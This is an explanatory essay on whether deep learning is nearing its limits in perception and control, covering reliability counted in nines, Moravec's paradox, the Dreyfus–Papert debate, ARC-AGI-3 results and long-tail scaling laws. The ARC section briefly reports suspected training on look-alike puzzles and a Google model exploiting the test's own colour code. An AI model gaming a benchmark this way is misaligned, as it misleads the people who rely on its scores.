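# Do deep learning's successes show how close it is to its limits in perception and control?

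## What would it mean for deep learning to reach its limit on seeing and acting?

Deep learning trains a computer to do a task from examples, so that nobody has to write out the rules. Since 2012 it has become the standard approach to two old problems in artificial intelligence, perception and control. Perception means turning sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of what is there. Control means choosing actions moment by moment so that a body or vehicle does what someone wants. Researchers disagree about how far deep learning will go on either. Errors may keep falling until people can trust a machine to drive a car or run a kitchen on its own, or progress may stop at a ceiling below that level. "Ceiling" can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

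### How a deep network learns

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of the method, describe the procedure in a review for the journal *Nature*. Take a program that has to label photographs as house, car, person or pet. The network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of millions of them. Pixels go in and a score for each label comes out. Before training the scores are useless. A training program compares them with the label that a person gave the photograph and computes a single number for the error, E. For each weight w it then works out how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little, which is the gradient ∂E/∂w, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

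new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this on small batches of photographs until the average error stops falling. Engineers then evaluate the network on a test set, which contains photographs not used in training.

The network is "deep" because it consists of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In an image network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. Engineers used to design such features by hand. A deep network learns them during training, which is deep learning's main advantage.

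A control network outputs an action, such as a steering angle, while the photograph network outputs a label. The system's policy is the learned function that maps what it senses to what it does. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) says that computer vision turns images into information, while robotic vision turns them into actions. Each action changes the camera's next image, so a fixed collection of labelled pictures is not enough to train on. Engineers use recordings of people doing the task, or reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and the training program makes the rewarded ones more likely.

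### Why seeing and acting looked harder than chess

In the 1960s researchers had programs that played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people. They then connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. In *Robots That Rove*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1984) recalled that a good picture reaches the computer as about a million numbers, and that finding a teacup among them was so hard that the first programs worked instead with bright blocks on a dark table. Even then, the programs could find and grab a block only sometimes, with luck, although they ran on more powerful computers than those used for chess and calculus. Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, moved in steps of a metre and needed about 15 minutes of computing before each. It took five hours to cross a large room, and its batteries were flat by the end.

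Four years later, Moravec (1988) stated the general claim in *Mind Children*. He wrote that getting computers to match adults at checkers or on an intelligence test was fairly easy, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. This is Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has worked on animal senses and movement for a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, so people see and walk very well without noticing that it is difficult.

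The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody ever tested the claim. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The tasks that remain will show the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general. He adds that people used to cite computer vision as a standard example, but stopped after deep learning transformed it around 2012. This is a good objection to using the paradox for forecasting. The paradox still holds up well enough as a description of the robots of the 1980s, some of which Moravec had built.

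Four results since then have made the old pessimism hard to sustain:

- In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, by missing the right label with all five of its guesses on 16.42% of pictures, against 26.17% for the runner-up, according to the results listed in *Deep Image* (2015).
- In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that combined deep networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
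- Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, now sells taxi rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel.
- Robots running learned policies have folded laundry, which earlier machines managed slowly if at all, because cloth hardly ever lies the same way twice.

### Counting reliability in nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. A system that fails in a fraction p of cases has −log₁₀ p nines.

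The number of nines needed depends on the job. A program that sorts holiday photographs with two nines (99% accuracy) puts ten pictures in every thousand into the wrong album, which few owners will mind. A driver who passes a hundred junctions a day with the same accuracy makes one mistake a day on average, which would mean a crash a day if every mistake caused one.

| Success per junction | Nines | Average time between mistakes, at 100 junctions a day |
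|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1 day |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 days |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 days |
| 99.999% | 5 | about 2.7 years |
| 99.9999% | 6 | about 27 years |

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% on ImageNet, the first published result to beat a trained person's 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. On this scale, an error of 4.94% is about 1.3 nines, which was remarkable for labelling photographs but would be far too low for driving.

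Reliability also falls faster in acting than in seeing, because actions come in sequences. The Stanford Cart took about twenty moves to complete a journey, and Moravec noted that every move had to be accurate for the journey to succeed. If each move succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the journey succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With three nines per move (99.9%), it succeeds 98% of the time. As long as failures are rare, making a task ten times longer lowers its reliability by about one nine.

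The number of nines in a reliability figure means little unless we know what is being counted. In aviation the unit is the flight hour, and the American regulator, the FAA, sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but still be unacceptable when it works alone. They also point out that an average success rate treats a formatting slip and a deleted database as the same event. An average success rate for driving would likewise treat a car that stops unnecessarily the same as a car that hits someone.

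### Four things called a ceiling

Some error is irreducible, because the input does not settle the right answer. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a grey animal, and that of all the animals that could have produced exactly those pixels 90% are wolves and 10% are dogs. The best possible program answers "wolf" and is wrong one time in ten, however long its training. In general the lowest error that any program can reach is the average, over all inputs x, of

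1 − max P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability that the right answer is y given the input x, and the maximum runs over all possible answers. On the road the clearest case is a child standing behind a parked van, who appears in no pixel of the camera image. A second camera across the street would show her, so error is irreducible only for a given input. Human performance is no guide to this floor. As *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* recounts, people's mistakes on ImageNet came mainly from telling similar categories apart, such as the 120 breeds of dog, and from not knowing that a category was on the list. A machine can avoid both.

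A method can have its own limit, beyond which more data stops helping, even when the input contains the answer. The standard example is the linear classifier, an older technique that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. LeCun and colleagues explain that it fails on raw pixels because two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, can differ in almost every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can be nearly identical.

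A two-pixel picture is enough to prove that such limits exist. Let each pixel be 1 if lit and 0 if dark, and suppose the classifier should answer "yes" only when exactly one is lit. It multiplies the pixels by weights a and b and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold t. To get the two "yes" pictures right, it needs a > t and b > t. To get the dark and fully lit pictures right, it needs 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t. But the first two conditions give a + b > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t is not negative, which contradicts the last condition. The classifier will therefore get at least one of the four pictures wrong, however many examples it trains on. A network with one more layer solves the problem easily. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether today's deep networks have a comparable gap in seeing or acting.

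Deep learning could also reach a practical limit, where lowering the error further would take too much training. This limit is easier to miss because the error never stops falling. Sünderhauf and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned to reach for a randomly placed target directly from pixels. The policy needed about 50 million steps of practice, which took 24 hours in simulation on a cluster of computers. They calculated that the real arm would have needed 53 days of nonstop practice, and reaching is the easy part of most jobs. If, for illustration, cutting the failure rate tenfold took a hundred times the practice, the arm would need more than 14 years. Scaling laws, fitted formulas for how error falls with data, model size and computation, are attempts to estimate these requirements. Simulation can reduce the time needed, but simulated images differ from real ones, and a policy can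 lose skill when engineers move it to the real robot.

The world also keeps producing new cases. A network trained on street scenes from 2015 had almost no examples of rental electric scooters, which a few years later were all over the pavements of large cities. Sünderhauf and colleagues list less dramatic changes that also do harm, such as those between night and day, summer and winter, and an office during and after working hours. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift. Networks handle it badly because the usual final layer divides its confidence among known labels, so an object of an unknown kind is labelled as a known kind, sometimes with a high score. Engineers can retrain the network on scooters, but by then something else has appeared, and the error settles at a level where retraining only just keeps up with new cases. The long tail, the mass of situations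 that are each rare but together common, is a different difficulty because those situations already exist. A large enough dataset would contain them, so the long tail is mostly a matter of the cost of collecting data.

All four can produce the same error curve, which drops and then flattens, but they require different responses. A better sensor won't overcome the limits of a linear classifier, and the child behind the van stays undetected even with a better network.

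### The network and the system around it

A trained network is usually one part of a larger machine, which can be more reliable than the network itself. Moravec gave an imaginary example in 1984. A robot has orders to go through the third door in a corridor and fetch a cup. The second door has garish posters on it and the light is poor, so the door recogniser misses it. The robot's count is now one short, and it heads through the fourth door, which opens onto a staircase. A separate program that only watches for drops in the floor takes over and backs the robot away. The robot avoids a fall but comes back without the cup, so the program improves its safety without making it better at its task.

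Such backups can greatly reduce errors if they fail independently of the network. If a network misses one obstacle in a hundred, and an independent sensor misses one in a hundred of those, the pair misses one in ten thousand. But fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and then the second sensor adds much less.

A driverless car may carry several layers of this kind: detailed maps, hand-written rules, radar and laser sensors beside the cameras, and remote assistance from people who advise the car in uncertain situations. The car can therefore improve even if its neural network does not. Combining the layers well requires the network to give accurate probabilities. Sünderhauf and colleagues would like a robot to treat a deep network as one more sensor and weigh its readings against the others, but they observed in 2018 that the confidence scores of typical networks were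 not accurate enough for that. Waymo's safety record reflects its whole system, so it does not show how many nines of reliability the networks would reach alone.

### What counts as "current methods"

Claims about deep learning's limits usually concern "current methods", which keep changing. LeCun and colleagues recall that in the late 1990s most of the field had abandoned neural networks. Researchers commonly thought that training would get stuck in poor solutions that no small change of the weights could improve, but this turned out to be rarely a problem with large networks. Around 2006 a group of researchers revived deep networks by first training them layer by layer on unlabelled data, and later work showed that this extra stage was needed only for small data sets. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, describes how the winning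 entry of 2012 added graphics processors and a training technique called dropout. Over the next two years, new network designs and training procedures cut the best error from 16.42% to 6.66%, while the contest's labelled training photographs stayed the same.

Deep learning's progress can be seen as one method improving or as several methods in succession. Narayanan says that the scientific ideas behind deep learning were largely in place in the 1980s. On that view, someone who declared in 1988 that current methods could not recognise objects was right about the computers of the day and wrong about the ideas. Because the term is so loosely defined, an optimist can count every repair as more deep learning, and a sceptic can call the same repair an admission that the old method had failed, so neither has to concede. A testable forecast has to specify the method and training data. For example,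 a test could refute the claim that a network trained only on camera recordings of human drivers will not get past 99.99% reliability per junction, whereas "deep learning will hit a wall" is too vague to test.

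## Does success on one hard problem show that the next will fall too?

Few people who expect deep learning to reach full reliability give a forecast as specific as the one about junctions. Most point to its record in labelling photographs, playing Go and driving, all of which had long seemed out of reach. They argue that the remaining failures in perception and control will disappear in the same way. People have made this argument since AI research began, and the main objection to it appeared soon after.

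### The fallacy of the successful first step

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, called this objection the fallacy of the successful first step. People commit the fallacy when they see a program do a small part of a job and assume that the rest is more of the same. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known critic of AI, compared them to someone who has climbed a hill and expects to reach the sky by walking on, even though getting higher than the hilltop takes something other than climbing.

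The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the point in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The Decoder's *The four big misconceptions of AI research* summarises the first misconception she describes as the belief that narrow skills and general intelligence lie on a single scale, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress. By that reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards landing on the moon.

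Mitchell and Dreyfus were writing about general intelligence, a much broader goal than driving. Someone can expect a car to reach six nines without believing that chess programs were on the way to human thought, and a car's failure rate really is a single scale. But a narrower version of the fallacy applies to driving, because the early and late nines may require different abilities. Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, quote an example from the writer Ted Chiang. A car trained on millions of miles of driving can still hit an overturned truck because such trucks are rare in its training data, while a person in a first driving lesson would know to stop. If Chiang is right, a network can reach the first nines by handling scenes that resemble its training examples, but reaching the last ones requires handling scenes unlike any of them.

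Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, gives a different reason for caution. He argues that we learn more about the problems than about the networks from deep learning's successes. Researchers had known for decades that a neural network can in principle represent any function from inputs to outputs, and so any behaviour. They did not know which functions were simple enough to fit in a network of practical size and be learned with the available data and computers. The discovery that labelling photographs is one of them was remarkable, but it does not settle whether safe driving is another. Darwiche adds that AlphaGo's win was only partly due to deep learning.

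These are good objections to the argument, but its conclusion may still be true. In 2017, Darwiche doubted that deep learning could pass a science test for middle-school pupils. Two years later Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that relied heavily on neural language models, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam. Bergstrom and West mocked people who admitted that language models could not yet do mathematics but said that they would only get better. The optimists had reasoned badly, but they were right about mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) credited the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory.

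### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus also claimed that the field had already stalled. He saw a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties, and concluded that programs were already close to their limit. Seymour Papert criticized this argument in a 1968 MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He pointed out that knowing a limit exists doesn't help a researcher who isn't told where it is. He also argued that anyone who alleges stagnation has to say how to measure progress and how much of it would refute the charge, which Dreyfus had not done.

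Papert's best example is a robot at MIT that picked up blocks. Dreyfus had observed that it took minutes to lift one, and concluded that the prospects for a ping-pong robot were poor. Papert replied that the time fell tenfold while Dreyfus's paper was in press, but he took no credit for this because the original figure had been meaningless. The delay came from the robot's electronic eye. The researchers had chosen a slow model that a program could point at any spot in the scene, because this made it easier to keep rewriting the vision programs, and they could have bought a faster one at any time. The important measure was how long the programs took to analyse the data once it was in the computer, which was milliseconds.

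Papert separated difficulties that cast doubt on a whole approach from those specific to the equipment used. He put software bugs in the second group. Dreyfus had cited the weak play of early chess programs, which were probably full of bugs, and then lost a game to a better-tested one. Papert also put the size of computers in the second group. He wrote that even if the failures of the day showed that a task was too much for the machines in use, one could still ask how a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do.

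That last remark has held up very well. The graphics processors behind the 2012 ImageNet win did more than a million times as many calculations per second as the computer that ran the block robot. But Papert underestimated the robot's other difficulties. Faster cameras arrived, as he said they would, and for decades afterwards robots still could not make sense of an ordinary room. Dreyfus had mistaken a slow camera for a deep problem, but the same experiment did contain a deep problem, which Papert made sound like routine work. Papert's distinction is the right one to draw, but neither he nor Dreyfus had a rule for drawing it before the problem was solved.

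### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offered something closer to a rule in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over seventy years of AI, he found that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Meanwhile computers got cheaper, and a cruder method that could use the extra computation overtook the clever one. In chess this was massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997. In speech recognition it was statistics, and in vision it was deep networks. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

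This argument is better than an appeal to past successes alone, because it gives a reason to expect more of them. A method improves as long as its main input keeps getting cheaper, and computation, the main input here, has been getting cheaper for many decades.

The lesson still doesn't settle the question about reliability, because it ranks methods against one another. Learning could beat hand-written rules at every task and still stop improving at 99.99% reliability on some of them. Progress may also be limited by something other than computation. The robot arm that would have needed 53 days of practice was short of experience, and a faster computer doesn't make a motor turn faster. Simulation turns computation into experience, but only to the extent that it is accurate.

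### Two methods that stalled and one that came back

If Sutton is right, an observer who knew his lesson should have been able to tell failing methods from promising ones at the time. Three cases from the history of AI provide a rough check of this.

Rule-based machine translation had its first success in 1954, when a program from IBM and Georgetown University translated some sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. In 1960 Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to explain why the obvious next step, adding more words and rules, would not be enough. To see that "pen" means an enclosure for a child, a translator has to know how big boxes and writing pens are, and no dictionary or grammar contains that. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than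 human translation, and most of the funding disappeared. Programs that learned from examples eventually replaced the rule-based ones. Darwiche notes that users had also lowered their demands by then. Early researchers compared translations with a perfect one, because a mistake in an intelligence report could cause a political crisis, while people reading a foreign web page value any improvement over no translation.

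Expert systems succeeded in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each order at the Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company millions of dollars a year. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and its maintainers had to change about half of them every year. Many companies found that keeping such a system up to date cost more than it was worth, and the market collapsed.

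Neural networks, by contrast, were underestimated. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The two-pixel picture on which a linear classifier fails is the simplest case of what they proved. Their proofs were correct, but they also thought that adding layers would be "sterile", though they called this an intuitive judgement and invited others to test it. A year earlier Papert had scolded Dreyfus for taking the failure of one algorithm as a sign that a problem was unsolvable. According to Darwiche, the results on perceptrons almost stopped research on neural networks. A practical way to train several layers became widely known only in 1986.

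Performance in 1970 would not have shown which approach could improve more, since the translation programs did far more than any perceptron. The work needed to repair a failure was a more useful clue. In a rule-based system, a person had to write a new rule and then check that it did not clash with the old ones. Growing from 1,000 rules to 6,000 raised the number of pairs that might clash from about 500,000 to about 18 million. A learning system needed more examples and more computation, both of which were going to get cheaper.

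Another clue was how wide a range of systems the known obstacle applied to. Bar-Hillel's example applied to every translation program that knew nothing about the world, however many rules it had. The proofs in *Perceptrons* covered single-layer networks, and Minsky and Papert knew that adding a second layer overcomes the simplest of the limits they proved.

An honest observer in 1970 might still have dismissed neural networks, because nobody had a good way to train the extra layers and a bigger computer would not have provided one. The clues are also easier to see in hindsight. They do favour today's networks over expert systems, since engineers can fix many of the networks' failures by adding data. Machine translation did eventually become good, so its limits in the 1960s came from the rules it used rather than from the problem itself.

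### ARC-AGI-3

Sutton also chose his examples after their outcomes were known. It is fairer to use a problem that somebody singled out in advance because current methods failed on it. The AI researcher François Chollet has done this since 2019 with the ARC tests, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on this version and 90.4% on a harder second version.

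As the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that had only grown in size and training data still did badly on the first version of the ARC-AGI test. Scores rose once companies had models that reason at length before they answer. A sceptic who said in 2022 that scaling up the models of the day would not solve the test would therefore have been right, but would have been wrong to predict that it would remain unsolved until 2026.

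ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed. A level is scored by comparing the number of moves h that a fairly good human player needed with the number a that the machine needed:

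score = (h/a)²

up to a cap. A machine that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. The overall score is therefore not a success rate, and it can't be converted into nines.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July commentary by Alberto, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, about twenty times its predecessor's score three months earlier. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% the same month. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The designers had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even once they could finish the games, but in its better set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

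That better set-up also produced the widely quoted figure of 99.9%. The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The second harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compacted long histories to fit its working memory. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, because without them it had to work out the game afresh at every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and open to every customer. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from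 the standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, is still dramatic.

Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, and The Decoder reports that it improved much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, although his test can't establish what Anthropic used. The foundation similarly suspects that models were trained on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. While solving one of those tests, a Google model used the test's own code for colours, which nobody had given it.

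Models did worse on work tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes GDPx, a test of long professional assignments that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. The best model completed 12% of the tasks and Astra 9.6%, although safety filters lowered both scores.

ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence about perception and control. It is turn-based because its designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception. The model receives each grid as exact text, nothing changes until it makes a move, and the games follow fixed rules. A self-driving car, by contrast, gets noisy images of a street that keeps changing while it decides what to do. ARC-AGI-3 does, however, give sceptics a reason not to treat a very low score today as a sign that the obstacle will last.

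### How much a success should change the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a run of successes can justify confidence in the next one. Suppose a driving system has a ceiling at one, two, three, four, five or six nines, all equally likely. A ceiling at four nines means the system can reach 99.99% but won't improve further. The chance that it can reach six nines is 1/6, or about 17%.

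Now the system reaches three nines, which rules out ceilings at one and two. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(six | reached three) = P(reached three | six) × P(six) ÷ P(reached three) = 1 × 1/6 ÷ 4/6 = 1/4

Going from one nine to three has cut the system's failures a hundredfold, but it has raised the chance that the ceiling is six nines only from 17% to 25%. Reaching three nines rules out the lower ceilings but doesn't favour any of the remaining ones, because a system with a ceiling of three nines would have got this far just as surely as one with a ceiling of six. Dreyfus's remark about the hill is right on this point.

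To change the estimate further, we need evidence that depends on where the ceiling is, such as the pace of improvement. Suppose the third nine came as quickly as the second, and that this happens 80% of the time when the ceiling is at five or six nines but only 40% of the time when it is at three or four. The chance that the ceiling is at six then rises from 1/4 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4), which is 1/3. We would have to fit curves to the progress of real methods to learn whether they slow down before they stall, and a method can also stall abruptly.

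Success on many problems is stronger evidence that the next one will be solved if the successes are independent of one another. A policy that drives well in ten very different cities has passed something like ten tests, while a model that solves ten puzzles after training on thousands of similar ones has passed perhaps one. The results on Witness matter for this reason.

The cause of the remaining failures can determine how much further a system can improve. Suppose engineers study the failures of the three-nines system and find that in a tenth of them the sensor data did not contain the answer, as with the child behind the parked van. Fixing all the other failures would cut the failure rate tenfold, to four nines, so the chance of reaching six nines with those sensors drops from 25% to zero, however fast progress has been. In general, if a share s of the failures is irreducible, the system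 can gain at most −log₁₀ s more nines. Going from three nines to six is therefore possible only if no more than one failure in a thousand is irreducible.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior, the set of odds that someone holds before seeing any evidence.

| Odds at the start | Chance of six nines at the start | Chance after reaching three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for ceilings at one to six | 17% | 25% |
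| Half on a ceiling at three, the rest shared equally | 10% | 12.5% |
| Half on a ceiling at six, the rest shared equally | 50% | 62.5% |
| One nine is certain, and each further nine is a coin toss | 3% | 12.5% |
| One nine is certain, and the method is equally likely to be strong (a 90% chance of each further nine) or weak (50%) | 31% | 59% |

If the system's limit is equally likely to be any whole number of nines from one to six, the chance of getting the next nine falls as the system improves, from 5/6 at one nine to 3/4 at three and 1/2 at five, but only because the list of possible limits stops at six.

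The last two rows come closest to the actual disagreement. If each nine is an independent 50% chance, a system that has reached three has less far to go but is no more likely to get the fourth. If we don't know whether the method is strong or weak, each success is also evidence that it is strong, and the chance of the next nine rises from 70% to 81%. Optimists reason the second way, and Sutton's essay supports this, since cheaper computation could help with every nine. Dreyfus thought that intelligent activity falls into separate classes, some of which no computer could ever handle, so he didn't take success in one class as evidence about the next.

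## What does each further cut in the error rate cost?

Even if nothing stops a system from reaching six nines, each nine may cost so much more than the last that nobody will pay for it. Two common rules for estimating that cost lead to very different forecasts.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called self-driving a "march of nines" in Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", where each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate. Around 2014 he had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car and thought a product was close, but a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that his team at Tesla went through two or three nines in about five years.

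The other rule is a power law, the usual form of a scaling law:

error = c × T^(−a)

Here T is the number of training examples, c is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. To cut the error tenfold, engineers have to multiply T by 10^(1/a).

| Exponent a | Data for one more nine | Data for three more nines | Years per nine if the data doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 3.3 |
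| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 10¹² times | 13 |
| 0.2 | 100,000 times | 10¹⁵ times | 17 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10³⁰ times | 33 |

The last column shows that both rules can hold at once. Under a power law, if data grows by a fixed percentage every year, each nine takes the same number of years. But with an exponent of 0.5, a company would have to multiply its data by ten every year to gain a nine every two years.

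Karpathy also counted all his team's work, including changes to its methods, while a scaling law describes one method given more data. He told Patel he wasn't sure whether the figure was two nines or three, which is too few to tell whether the work per nine was constant or rising. His rule is therefore weak evidence for a forecast, though it is a good warning about demonstrations.

### How a long tail produces a power law

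In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) tried to explain why experiments with large networks usually give exponents below 1/2. Standard theory gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1 for a model with a fixed number of parameters, depending on how error is measured. Hutter suspected that the exponents are smaller because the data keeps containing new things, however much of it there is, and he built the simplest model he could to test this.

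Suppose driving consists of an endless list of distinct situations, ranked from most to least common. Situation i occurs with probability pᵢ, proportional to i^(−b), where b is greater than 1. The tail is heavier when b is closer to 1. The learner only memorises, so it handles a situation correctly only if it has seen that situation before. Its error after T samples is the probability that the next situation is new.

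1. The chance that situation i is missing from all T samples is (1 − pᵢ)^T, or about e^(−T·pᵢ). This is close to 0 if pᵢ is well above 1/T and close to 1 if pᵢ is well below it.
2. The samples therefore contain roughly those situations with pᵢ above 1/T. Since pᵢ is proportional to i^(−b), these are the ranks up to about k = T^(1/b).
3. The error is the total probability of all the ranks beyond k. Adding up i^(−b) from k onwards gives about k^(−(b−1)) / (b−1).
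4. Putting in k = T^(1/b) gives an error proportional to T^(−(b−1)/b).

With b = 2, the exponent is 0.5. A million samples cover roughly the thousand most common situations, and about one situation in a thousand is still new. Cutting that to one in ten thousand takes a hundred million samples. With b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and each tenfold cut in the error rate takes 100,000 times as much data. Most of the extra data is wasted because, once the error rate is one in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 new samples repeat situations already covered.

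If the list is finite, with m equally likely situations, the error instead falls as e^(−T/m), and each nine takes the same number of samples, about 2.3 × m. This is Karpathy's rule with data in place of work. Hutter saw something similar with the words of a book, where the error followed a power law for a while and then fell faster because the book contains a finite number of different words. A company that restricts its cars to one city in good weather shortens the list of situations.

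Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, because real networks generalise: one that has seen an overturned van may cope with an overturned truck. But generalising doesn't automatically improve the exponent. If a network treats every ten neighbouring situations on the list as one, it needs fewer samples to reach any given error rate, but each further tenfold cut in that rate still multiplies the data needed by the same factor as without the grouping. To reduce that factor, the network has to generalise more widely as the cases get rarer.

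### Noise from ordinary driving

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that networks do even worse than the memoriser. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua are the chief technology officer and chief executive of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They point out that a driver often has several good options, but the recording shows only the one chosen. If a network correctly gives two options a probability of 50% each, training still corrects it every time towards whichever one the driver took. These corrections cancel on average but never exactly, and because they change weights that other situations also use, they disturb what the network is learning about rare cases.

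To see how large the effect is, take a rare situation with probability p and train for T steps on one example each.

- The situation appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction. The signal is therefore about pT.
- Almost all the other steps push that weight up or down at random. T random pushes add up to about √T times the size of one push. If the input consists of d numbers, only about 1/√d of each push falls on the weight in question, so the noise is about √(T/d).
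- The network can learn the situation once the signal matches the noise, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d·p²). The memoriser needs about 1/p.

In the long tail, p at rank k is proportional to k^(−b), so learning everything up to that rank takes a T proportional to k^(2b). The remaining error is proportional to k^(−(b−1)) as before, which makes it proportional to T^(−(b−1)/(2b)). This exponent is half the memoriser's. For b = 1.25 it is 0.1 instead of 0.2, so each further nine takes ten billion times the data instead of 100,000 times.

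That would be close to a practical ceiling, but the calculation is for a small network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua built for the purpose, with one hidden layer and a single ambiguous situation that makes up 90% of the data. The noise doesn't raise the number of samples needed for cases more common than 1 in d, because encountering them takes more samples than overcoming the noise. It can raise the number a lot for rarer cases. With d = 10,000, a one-in-a-million case needs 100 million samples instead of one million.

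The argument about later training also has a gap. In the finished network that the two describe, the units for rare cases output zero whenever the common situation appears. Gradient descent doesn't change a unit's incoming weights while its output is zero, so the noise should stop reaching those weights once the network reaches that state. The companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), calls the proof rigorous, but the appendix only compares the likely sizes of signal and noise and doesn't follow the network through training.

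Other results show that ambiguity and a long tail aren't enough to halve the exponent. Hutter found that random labels left his exponent unchanged for squared error if the memoriser averages its stored labels. In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied gradient descent itself, with noisy labels, one pass through the data and steps that shrink during training. They proved that the error above the floor falls with the memoriser's exponent, up to a logarithmic factor. They measured an exponent of 0.49 in a simulation where the theory predicted 0.5.

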